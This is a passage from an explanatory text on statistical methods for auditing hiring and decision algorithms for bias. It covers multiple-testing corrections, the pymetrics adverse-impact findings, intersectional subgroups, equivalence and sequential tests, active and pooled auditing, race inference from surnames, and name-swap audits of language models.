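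A large number of tests also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a test finds a difference in one out of 20 cases where none exists, so 772 tests of even-handed positions would produce about 39 false alarms (fewer once the ratio must also be below 0.8). The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model really selected both groups at the same rate. The auditor ranks the m tests from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the highest rank k for which

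p-value at rank k ≤ (k/m) × 0.05

The auditor then flags the tests from rank 1 to rank k. Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three jobs. The fourth would have been significant if tested alone, but it exceeds its limit of 0.04. For independent tests, the method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5% or less. Five percent of the 82 flagged positions would be about four.

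The correction removed 54 of the original 136 positions. Whether it is appropriate depends on the purpose of the analysis. A researcher who wants to know how common adverse impact is across a vendor's clients needs the correction, but a regulator investigating one employer over one job is running a single test, and the vendor's other 771 positions have no bearing on it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore say that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement.

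Missing data on race are a more serious problem. About 62% of applicants did not place themselves in any of the four groups. Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information, and applicants can decline to give it. The researchers expect that they underestimated adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race and had to leave out positions where too few applicants did. That is a fair inference about the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, since people who disclose their race may play the games differently from people who do not.

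### Why the checks missed it

Bommasani and colleagues do not test why models that had passed the company's checks still produced these disparities. In an interview for Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Bana stressed that they have no causal evidence. She guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She added that the models learn from each client's existing employees, who are probably not very diverse. Both suggestions could explain why a model was biased, but not why the bias-group test failed to catch it, because that test compares outcomes by race and should detect a proxy whatever its source.

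A more likely reason is that a model can pass on the bias group and fail on the applicants for a particular job, which worried the 2021 auditors. Chance may also play a part if a model barely passed. The company's retesting should have caught many of these cases. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged positions used a model that pymetrics later replaced, so it is unclear whether the retesting failed or came too late for the applicants already rejected.

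The 2021 audit and the 2026 study are compatible. Wilson and colleagues established that pymetrics ran the test it claimed to run. Even if they had also examined how their seven models treated real applicants, they might have found no adverse impact. If 10.62% of models have adverse impact on Black applicants, a random sample of seven has about a 46% chance of including none of those models.

Pymetrics has not publicly answered the new findings, and its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment for Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). In its guide for applicants, *Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics states that a yearly audit by BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues work, ensures that its tools comply with the law. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) is one of these audits. The city's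 rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers, so passing such an audit would not rebut a finding about individual positions.

In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Bana advises employers to make position-level reporting a condition of the contract. She also suggests advancing a small random sample of the applicants the algorithm would reject and tracking how they perform. This would provide the outcomes for rejected applicants needed to check equalised odds.

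### Counting decisions by applicant

An auditor can also group decisions by the person who received them. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them for every position it screens in that time, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. One poor performance can therefore hurt a person's applications to several companies. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, about 3% would be rejected for all four if the rejection rate for each position were 42% (the average in the data) and the decisions were independent.

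Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) were rejected from all of them. That is a small group, but rejection from every position was more common than expected by chance at every number of applications. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But people tend to apply for similar jobs. In a simulation that allowed for this, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

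It is harder to tell how much of this the vendor causes. A weak candidate will fail with many employers even if each uses a different method, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and total rejection was about as common as chance would predict. But those researchers had made the résumés about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because it removes the main reason for independent employers to reject the same person. The shared game results are better evidence because they show directly how one assessment affects several applications.

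### Groups within groups

Combining groups can hide a disparity, just as combining jobs can. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a model selects 70 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 70 white women. It has selected half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so the impact ratios for race and for sex are both 1.0. But Black women have an impact ratio of 30/70, or 0.43, relative to Black men or white women.

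To find such cases, an auditor has to test intersectional groups, which combine two or more characteristics. Wilson and colleagues left them out because the EEOC's categories did not include them. The company was interested in the question, but feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations did not require could lead to a legal dispute.

Bommasani and colleagues did test the intersections. The share of Black women's applications that went to positions with adverse impact on Black women was 43.84%, and the equivalent share for Black men was 35.43%, compared with 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. The pooled selection rates of Black women (53.0%) and Black men (52.0%) hardly differ, so the data give little sign of the pattern in the example above. Part of the increase in adverse impact comes from the method. Each group's selection rate is divided by that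 of the most selected group, and splitting four racial groups by sex usually raises the highest rate. The average ratio for white men was also lower (0.92) than for white applicants as a whole (0.96). A certificate that covers intersections should therefore state the comparison group, because changing it can alter the verdict even if every selection rate stays the same.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of characteristics. Suppose an auditor records ten characteristics with two values each. To define a group, the auditor either picks one of the two values or ignores the characteristic, for each of the ten. This gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, not counting the whole population, and most of them would contain very few people. Testing them all at the 5% level would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms if the model treated everyone alike.

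Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, gave the problem its name. A model engages in "fairness gerrymandering" if it looks fair for each broad group but violates fairness for some subgroup defined by a combination of characteristics. They proposed a stricter standard, which for selection rates requires every subgroup g in a chosen collection to satisfy

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

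Here P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the applicants and the model selects them 20 percentage points less often than applicants overall, so the left side is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The weighting keeps tiny groups, whose rates are mostly noise, from dominating the result, but it also gives them the least protection. A subgroup with the same 20-point disadvantage but only 1% of the applicants would score 0.002 and pass almost any tolerance.

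The standard is also hard to check. To find the worst-treated subgroup, an auditor must find the rule that best predicts rejection from protected characteristics. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is as hard as a learning problem with no known efficient general solution, even when the subgroups are simple combinations such as "Black and female and over 40". In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often find badly treated subgroups in real data, and the auditor can then point to them. But a search that finds none is an awkward basis for a certificate, because a badly treated subgroup may still exist.

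*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a method that lets an auditor make statements about many subgroups that are all valid at once. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates the effect of chance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the audit data. In simplified form, the auditor draws thousands of samples of the same size as the original data, with repetition allowed, and records the largest error across all subgroups in each one. A subgroup's error is the distance between its result in that sample and its result in the full data. The auditor then finds the margin that covers the largest error in 95% of the samples and applies it to every subgroup. Because this margin allows for the worst case, the auditor can pick the most alarming subgroup after seeing the results and still report a valid bound for it.

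The method can certify subgroups whose disparity is within a stated tolerance. A variant flags those that exceed it, while limiting the share of false alarms as the Benjamini-Hochberg correction does. The method works for almost any fairness measure and requires no access to the model's internals. However, the margin of error widens when one guarantee covers many groups. For a single group of 100 people with a selection rate of 50%, the usual margin is about ten percentage points either way. For a joint guarantee covering 60 separate groups of that size, it is about 17 points. Many of the smaller groups would then get neither a certificate nor a flag, because their data would be compatible with both equal treatment and a serious disparity.

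## What a limited sample can show

After choosing the measure, the decisions and the groups, an auditor has to reach a verdict from the model's answers. Auditors use statistical tests to tell a real difference between groups from one that arose by chance in the sample, and to work out how many answers they need.

### Could the gap be chance?

Suppose the employer's model selects 50% of men and 39% of women. The parity gap is 11 points and the impact ratio is 0.78, just below four-fifths. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor supposes that the model really selects both groups at the same rate, and then divides the observed gap by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

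z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined (44.5% if they are equal in size). A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

With 100 people per group, the denominator is 0.070 and z is about 1.6. An even-handed model would produce a gap at least this large in about 12% of samples, so the result is not significant. With 1,000 people per group, the denominator falls to 0.022 and z rises to about 4.9. An even-handed model would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a million samples. The ratio is 0.78 in both cases, but only the larger sample gives the auditor good evidence that the model favours men.

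A small sample also makes a real disparity easy to miss. If the true rates are 50% and 39%, an auditor who tests 100 people per group will get a significant result only about 35% of the time. A very large sample can make even a minor disparity statistically significant. With 50,000 people per group, rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 3.2, although the ratio of the rates is 0.98 and few people would call the difference serious. An auditor therefore needs to report the size of the gap as well as its significance.

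To estimate the gap to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this many people in each group:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 0.05² ≈ 750

Halving the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5 takes four times as many people, or about 3,000 per group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. The margin depends most on the size of the smaller group. It is about six points either way with 500 men and 500 women, but about ten if the same 1,000 people are 900 men and 100 women.

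### Failing to find unfairness and showing fairness

The auditor with 100 people per group found no significant gap, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from three points in women's favour to 25 points in men's. The data are compatible with both a fair model and a very unfair one, so they give an employer little basis for claiming that the model is fair.

An auditor using the ordinary test presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise. To certify fairness, the auditor can reverse the presumption with an equivalence test. The auditor sets a tolerance, say five points, and presumes that the true gap is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out. To check this, the auditor computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which leaves a 5% chance of error on each side, and passes the model if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

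Suppose a second model selects 46% of men and 45% of women. With 100 people per group, the interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +13 points, so the model does not pass. Increasing the sample to 1,000 per group narrows the interval to between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and the model passes. An audit would need about 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing a model that selects exactly half of each group.

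The same reasoning applies to a certificate of an impact ratio of at least 0.8 with 95% confidence. If an auditor tests 100 men and 100 women and the model selects 50 of each, the measured ratio is 1.0, but the lower confidence limit is about 0.79, so even this perfect result would not support the certificate. With 1,000 people per group and half of the men selected, the measured ratio would have to be at least about 0.87 to support it.

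The choice of presumption also affects how much data the auditee wants to supply. An employer gains from supplying little data under the ordinary test, since a small sample rarely produces a significant gap, but gains from supplying more under an equivalence test. Drug regulators likewise put the burden on the applicant when they require the maker of a generic medicine to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. In a risk-limiting election audit, officials keep examining ballots until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won. *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), an undergraduate thesis, draws on election audits to design a test of the four-fifths rule.

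Reversing the burden of proof puts small organisations at a disadvantage. An employer with 40 applicants a year could not pass with a five-point tolerance, however fair its model. Auditors could reasonably be allowed to give a third verdict, "undetermined", and the employer could then add data from later years. A regulator would still have to decide whether the employer may use the model in the meantime.

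### Checking the evidence as it arrives

All these calculations assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Many auditors would rather stop once the answer is clear, but with the ordinary test this produces more false alarms. If an auditor checks an even-handed model at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first z beyond 1.96, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. Sequential tests correct for these repeated checks.

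Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test as a gambling game. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round, the auditor obtains one decision for a man, M, and one for a woman, W, where 1 means selected and 0 means rejected. The auditor then updates the sceptic's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(M − W)]

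The sceptic must set the stake λ before the round. If λ is 0.2, the sceptic gains 20% when the model selects the man and rejects the woman, loses 20% in the reverse case, and otherwise breaks even. Against a fair model, gains and losses balance on average. The chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm therefore stops and declares the model unfair if the wealth reaches 20.

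With true rates of 50% and 39%, the sceptic can expect about 30 wins and 20 losses in 100 rounds. Wealth grows about 3.4-fold every 100 rounds and passes 20 after roughly 250. This assumes a good stake from the start. In the actual method, the stake starts at zero and a formula adjusts it after each round based on past results, so the test takes longer. The stake can also become negative, which means betting that the model favours women.

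The 5% limit holds however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops. The test will eventually detect a constant gap, and the expected number of rounds this takes grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. An auditor who runs out of data early may make one final check with a random number. With a wealth of 10, this check has a 50% chance of declaring the model unfair. This is statistically valid, but a company that failed because of the draw would surely object.

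To allow a tolerance, the auditor plays two games at once, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts the tolerance from the gap in every round. If each sceptic starts with 1, the threshold doubles to 40. The test also takes longer, because only the excess over the tolerance counts. Detecting an 11-point gap with a five-point tolerance takes more than three times as many rounds as detecting the same gap with no tolerance.

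In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see what gaps chance would produce. Repeating the permutation test on each new batch raised far too many false alarms. Tightening its threshold after each batch reduced them but slowed the test, and betting nearly always detected the unfair model sooner at a given false-alarm rate. Chugg and colleagues graph the savings but do not give an average number of queries saved. Their method can only show that a model is unfair, so an auditor cannot conclude that a model is fair because the sceptic's wealth stays low.

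### A sequential test with two verdicts

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a test that can end in a pass or a fail. The auditor needs a pool of cases with known group membership and the model's decision on each case they query, as well as a tolerance and a maximum number of queries. For equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified people only, the auditor must also know who is qualified.

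The test is based on likelihood, the probability of getting exactly the answers received so far if the true selection rates had particular values. After each query, the auditor finds the pair of rates with a gap above the tolerance that best explains the answers, and the best pair with a gap within it. The auditor then compares the two:

Λ = ln( highest likelihood with a gap above 0.05 / highest likelihood with a gap of 0.05 or less )

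The model fails if Λ reaches 2.77, which means the best unfair explanation makes the answers 16 times as likely as the best fair one does. It passes if Λ falls to −1.56, where the best fair explanation makes them 4.75 times as likely. Between these thresholds, the auditor keeps querying, and the audit ends without a verdict if the queries run out. With selection rates of 50% and 39%, the best unfair explanation makes the answers only about 1.4 times as likely after 100 people per group, but about 39 times as likely after 1,000. A pass takes weaker evidence than a fail because the thresholds allow nominal risks of 20% for passing an unfair model and 5% for failing a fair one.

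The researchers tested models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000, using sex as the protected characteristic. They ran each audit 20 times with a limit of 4,000 queries. These are the results for the better-trained model on each dataset, when the auditor saw only decisions:

| Data and measure | True gap | Average queries | Correct verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California survey, parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
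| Adult census data, parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| California survey, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |
| Adult census data, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |

A fixed sample of up to 4,000 queries gave the correct verdict in at least 95% of runs in every row. The sequential test saved the most queries, 95%, where the gap was far above the tolerance. The saving was that large partly because the fixed sample was 4,000 queries, which nobody expecting a 17-point gap would plan. But auditors rarely know the gap in advance, and with a sequential test they don't have to guess it. In the last row, the comparison is unfair to the sequential test because the fixed sample was the entire pool of 3,362 qualified people. The researchers had used that pool to define the correct verdict, so the fixed sample could not be wrong.

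Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim an exact limit on errors, because they borrowed their thresholds from a simpler kind of test. In practice, the main problem was audits that reached no decision. Across all their decision-only audits, none of the 120 runs on unfair models ended in a pass, and two of the 40 runs on fair models ended in a fail. Access to the model's raw scores reduced the average for the first row to 708 queries, but the auditor was then comparing average scores rather than decisions.

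### Choosing which cases to query

The methods so far sample cases at random, but an auditor who knows something about the model can often learn more by choosing them. Suppose the auditor knows that a model selects everyone whose test score reaches some whole number from 1 to 100, but not which number. Asking about an applicant with a score of 50 rules out half the possibilities, and seven queries are enough to find the threshold. The auditor can then apply the rule to any number of applicants without further queries, whereas random sampling would take about 750 applicants per group to estimate the gap in selection rates to within five percentage points.

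*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalises this idea. The auditor starts with a family of possible models, such as all linear scoring rules, and a large set of applicant profiles. After each answer from the real model, the auditor discards the models that would have answered differently, then finds the largest and smallest parity gaps among those that remain. Once these differ by no more than twice the permitted error, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint. If the real model belongs to the family, the estimate is certain to be within the permitted error. The same guarantee covers any other model in the family that gives the same answers, so it still holds if the company switches to one of these after the audit.

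The best next query is the one that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case, but finding it is computationally infeasible for large families. Yan and Zhang therefore provide a faster, randomised method that needs somewhat more queries. How much either method saves depends on the family. For a permitted error of ε, random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, or 10,000 for an error of one percentage point. For a linear rule with 20 features that are normally distributed within each group, a number of queries proportional to 20 is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. But for very flexible families, they prove that no method can do much better than random sampling in the worst case.

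Large language models are too flexible for an auditor to list all the possible models. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with two small language models in a method called BAFA. The auditor trains both to reproduce the audited model's answers so far, but pushes one towards the largest possible gap between groups and the other towards the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two disagree most, retrains them and repeats, stopping when half the difference between the two models' gaps is no more than the permitted error.

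BAFA does not estimate a parity gap. It compares how well the model ranks cases within each group, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one (the AUC). The auditor therefore needs a pool of texts with known groups and correct answers. The researchers compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group:

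| Audited model | Permitted error | BAFA queries | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The savings in queries are large for precise estimates and modest for rough ones. The researchers counted queries until the average error over 20 runs fell below the limit, which required knowing the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the two small models to decide when to stop. The range between them contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues warn against treating the range as a guarantee when the audited model is very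 different from the small ones. BAFA was also less accurate than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries to GPT-4.1-mini, and its repeated training takes a lot of computing.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) handles several groups at once without reconstructing the model. Each query contains one person from every group, and the company reports only the differences between the model's decisions. If the model selects a white applicant but rejects a Black and an Asian applicant, the auditor learns that the white applicant did better than both and that the other two did equally well. If it selects all three or rejects all three, the auditor sees only zeros. These differences are enough to compute parity gaps, because the average difference between paired members of two groups equals the gap between their selection rates, however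 the auditor pairs them.

The auditor begins with a family of "bias probes", functions that predict these differences, and draws sets of people at random from a pool. If the remaining probes all make the same prediction for a set, the auditor skips it. If their predictions differ, the auditor queries the company and discards the probes that were wrong. The auditor stops after a preset number of draws, which depends on the permitted error, the confidence level and the complexity of the family. With the chosen confidence, the final probe is wrong about at most a share ε of sets, so its estimate of any parity gap is off by at most 2ε.

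Ajarra and Basu prove that, for some families of probes, the number of queries grows only slowly as the auditor demands more precision. For other families, choosing queries gives no such advantage over random sampling. They also prove that finding a small set of queries that would reveal the whole model is computationally hard, which should make companies more willing to take part. Their guarantee depends on having the right family of probes, just as Yan and Zhang's depends on having the right family of models. Random sampling needs no such assumption, so it remains the safer basis for a certificate when the auditor knows little about the system.

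### Auditors who pool their answers

A hospital, an employer and a civil-society group might all want to audit the same model, but each may have too few cases and be unable to share them because they contain private information. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each auditor share only four counts: how many people from each of two groups it asked about, and how many in each group received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives exactly the parity gap that one auditor would have found with all the cases. Pooling therefore doesn't reduce the total number of queries, but it divides them among the auditors and covers more kinds of people.

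Averaging the auditors' separate estimates would be much less reliable. In an experiment with 20 auditors and a language model that flags toxic comments, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 when the auditors had similar collections of comments. When their collections differed greatly, that range was 1.81, out of a possible 2, and many auditors got the direction of the disparity wrong.

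When auditors share only counts, they can also cheat easily, because nobody can check the counts. A dishonest auditor working for the company can invent counts that cancel out the disparity. In the Auditopus system, auditors report in rounds and compare each participant's new counts with that participant's earlier ones. An honest auditor who draws at random from a fixed collection should report similar rates each time. A report that deviates by three standard deviations gets only a sixteenth of the normal weight.

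The test used a model that guesses occupations, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without the defence, the unfair model passed in 97% of audits and the average error in the parity gap was 0.158. With the defence, it passed in 3% and the average error was 0.034. When the true gap was only slightly above the tolerance, the model still passed in 9% of audits. The defence caught the simulated dishonest auditors because they kept adjusting their counts to offset those of the honest ones. A dishonest auditor who reported the same false rates from the first round would be harder to catch, but less able to steer the result precisely.

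### When the auditor has to guess people's groups

A larger sample does not help if the auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group. Race was missing for many applicants in the pymetrics data, and US lenders generally may not ask for race outside mortgage lending. US auditors often infer race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method uses census data on what share of people with a given surname belong to each group and how each group is distributed across neighbourhoods.

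Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that an applicant with that name lives in an area that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and three in 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3) = 1/3

An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group would count this applicant as white, and would be wrong for one in three applicants like this one. Such errors usually make groups look more alike. Suppose a model selects 50% of white applicants and 39% of Black applicants, and 20% of the people in each inferred group belong to the other. The auditor will measure rates of 47.8% and 41.2%. The gap shrinks from 11 percentage points to 6.6, and the ratio rises from 0.78 to 0.86, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. Collecting more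 data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

The error can also make the gap look larger than it is. Suppose the method mistakes 200 of 1,000 Black applicants for white because they live in mostly white, wealthier areas, and the model selects 55% of those 200 but only 35% of the other 800. The true selection rate for Black applicants is 39%, but the auditor measures 35%. If the model also selects 50% of 1,000 white applicants, the auditor measures a gap of about 16 points instead of 11.

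Some auditors split each person across groups, counting the applicant above as one-third Black and two-thirds white. This gives the right rates only if the model treats Black and white people with the same surname and address alike, which is one of the things an audit is meant to test. A better check is to obtain self-reported race for a random subsample and measure how often, and for whom, the method is wrong. Auditors can also avoid guessing race by computing the highest and lowest ratios consistent with the data they have.

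### When only selected people have outcomes

Whether a model meets equalised odds can depend on the missing outcomes for rejected people. In the warehouse example, the model selected 30 of 100 women, of whom 24 would do well. If six of the 70 rejected women would also have done well, the model missed 20% of the capable women. If 24 of them would have, it missed half. The employer's records would look the same in both cases, so the auditor could not tell from them which is true.

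The auditor can obtain some of these outcomes by giving rejected people a chance, as Bana suggested for hiring. *Cost Efficient Fairness Audit Under Partial Feedback* (Das, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this at low cost for equalised odds, using loans as the main example. The bank knows which approved applicants repaid, and the auditor can have it approve some applicants whom the model rejected. Collecting each of these applicants' details costs a little, and a default costs much more.

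A simple approach is to approve every rejected applicant until there are enough outcomes for each group. This wastes money, because the auditor keeps paying for outcomes in the larger group while waiting for enough from the smaller one. The improved method requests outcomes only from the group for which the auditor still needs them. The auditor can then tell, at a chosen confidence level, whether the difference in error rates is within the tolerance or exceeds it by at least a set margin ε. There is no guarantee for differences in between. The method's cost grows with 1/ε², and Das and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no method can do substantially better.

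The auditor can save more under stronger assumptions. If applicants who would repay and those who would default have clearly different characteristics, and those characteristics follow a known type of distribution, the auditor can infer much of the missing information from the characteristics alone, and the number of extra defaults no longer grows with 1/ε². In experiments on income and law-school data, the researchers' methods cost about 50% less than the simple alternatives. The researchers count the bank's losses but not the harm to borrowers who default on loans they would otherwise not have received. In hiring, the equivalent trial is an interview or a short period of work, which exposes the applicant to much less risk.

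## Tests that change only a name or a group

An auditor who has no outcome data can still use a paired test to find out whether a system treats two groups differently. The auditor submits two invented applicants who match in everything except a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the system's answers. If the answers differ consistently, the signal must be the cause.

### Fictitious applicants, real employers

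Social scientists developed the method to study human recruiters. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with distinctively white names got about 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with distinctively Black names. For a much larger study, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies.

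The researchers sent four pairs of applications to most jobs over several days. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race. Recruiters might notice two identical applications, so the researchers assigned schools, work histories and ages at random, which made the two groups of applicants alike on average.

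Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is about 0.92, so these employers would pass the four-fifths rule as a group. But the gap of 2.1 percentage points is strong evidence of disparate treatment, because only the names differed systematically. Companies also differed widely, and the worst fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women fared equally well on average, but only because the companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

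### What a paired test can and cannot find

A paired test avoids three problems of other audits. The auditor assigns each applicant's group instead of guessing it from a surname and address. The two applicants are equally qualified, so different base rates can't explain a gap between their results. And the auditor doesn't need to know who would have done the job well.

A paired test detects only a response to the name or group label that it changes. Swapping the name on a CV leaves any career break in place, so the test would miss the career-break penalty that counterfactual fairness can catch. The pymetrics models used game results as input and did not use names, so swapping names could not have revealed the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found. A paired test that finds no difference is therefore evidence against disparate treatment but provides little evidence about disparate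 impact.

### Putting the test to a language model

Auditors now use the same design on language models that screen CVs or advise on decisions. They write a fixed prompt with blanks, called a template, and fill the blanks with different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) made four pairs of profiles for each of about 6,000 real job advertisements. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in having a Black or a white name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs for each model.

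The quantity they estimated is the difference in the share of "yes" answers:

gap = P(yes | white name) − P(yes | Black name)

Only pairs with two different answers contribute to it. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white name got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black name did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test then checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

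χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result here is about 186, and an even-handed model would exceed 3.84 in only 5% of audits. (Four pairs share each advertisement and are not fully independent, but the result held when the researchers allowed for this.)

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose a model accepts about half of the applicants in 1,000 pairs and gives different answers in only 50 pairs, favouring the white name in 35 and the Black name in 15. McNemar's test on this two-point gap gives a chi-squared statistic of 7.2, which is significant. The ordinary test for two separate samples gives a z of 0.9, which is not significant, because it treats differences between jobs and qualifications as noise.

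A language model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because it usually picks its words with some randomness. Gao and colleagues used a setting that always picks the most likely word, which removes most, but not always all, of this variation. Other auditors repeat each prompt and compare the gap between groups with the gap between repeats. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake they made in this comparison. They divided the range of scores across six groups by the difference between two runs, and took the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. The range of six random draws is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so a model that treated the groups alike would have produced nearly the same ratio.

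### Audits that disagree

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by almost exactly the margin that Kline and colleagues had found among human recruiters. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers suspect that changes in how companies train models to behave well explain the reversal, but they did not test this, and GPT-3.5-turbo was the only older model in the study.

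*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. However, the adjectives also differed, with men more often "decisive" and women more often "empathetic". When the researchers held the wording constant for 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns still had a detectable effect in four of eight tests, where they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The two audits do not necessarily contradict each other, because a model that invites more women to interview could still suggest lower pay for them.

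*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no evidence that models treat groups differently. The study sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, which is within chance.

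The researchers also checked whether their test could detect a disparity. They added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and reliably detected the larger ones, but not the smallest. With more data on hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty against Black applicants as large as the biggest racial penalty in an earlier study of charitable aid. They could not rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage. The advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference they measured, but the gap between the two could be due to chance.

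These results suggest that gaps in recent models are often small in simple tests, and that which group is favoured depends on the model and on what the auditor asks for. They don't support a general claim that language models favour one group, so an employer would have to test its own model on its own decision.

### What a name signals

A name carries information beyond race and sex. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models choose between two first names to complete a sentence, and collected 300,000 answers. Gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by the age the name suggests, its popularity and, last, race. Names also suggest social class. When Morla and colleagues asked models directly what class a name suggested, the answers varied with the race the name was meant to signal.

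Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing names carefully. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, starts from 533 full names that people had rated for race, gender and perceived character. It uses 40 names with similar ratings for competence and hard work, and the average for each race is within 0.1 of the overall average on a five-point scale. Kline and colleagues checked afterwards whether employers treated names of the same race and sex differently, and found no significant evidence that they did. This supports the view that employers were reacting mainly to race and sex.

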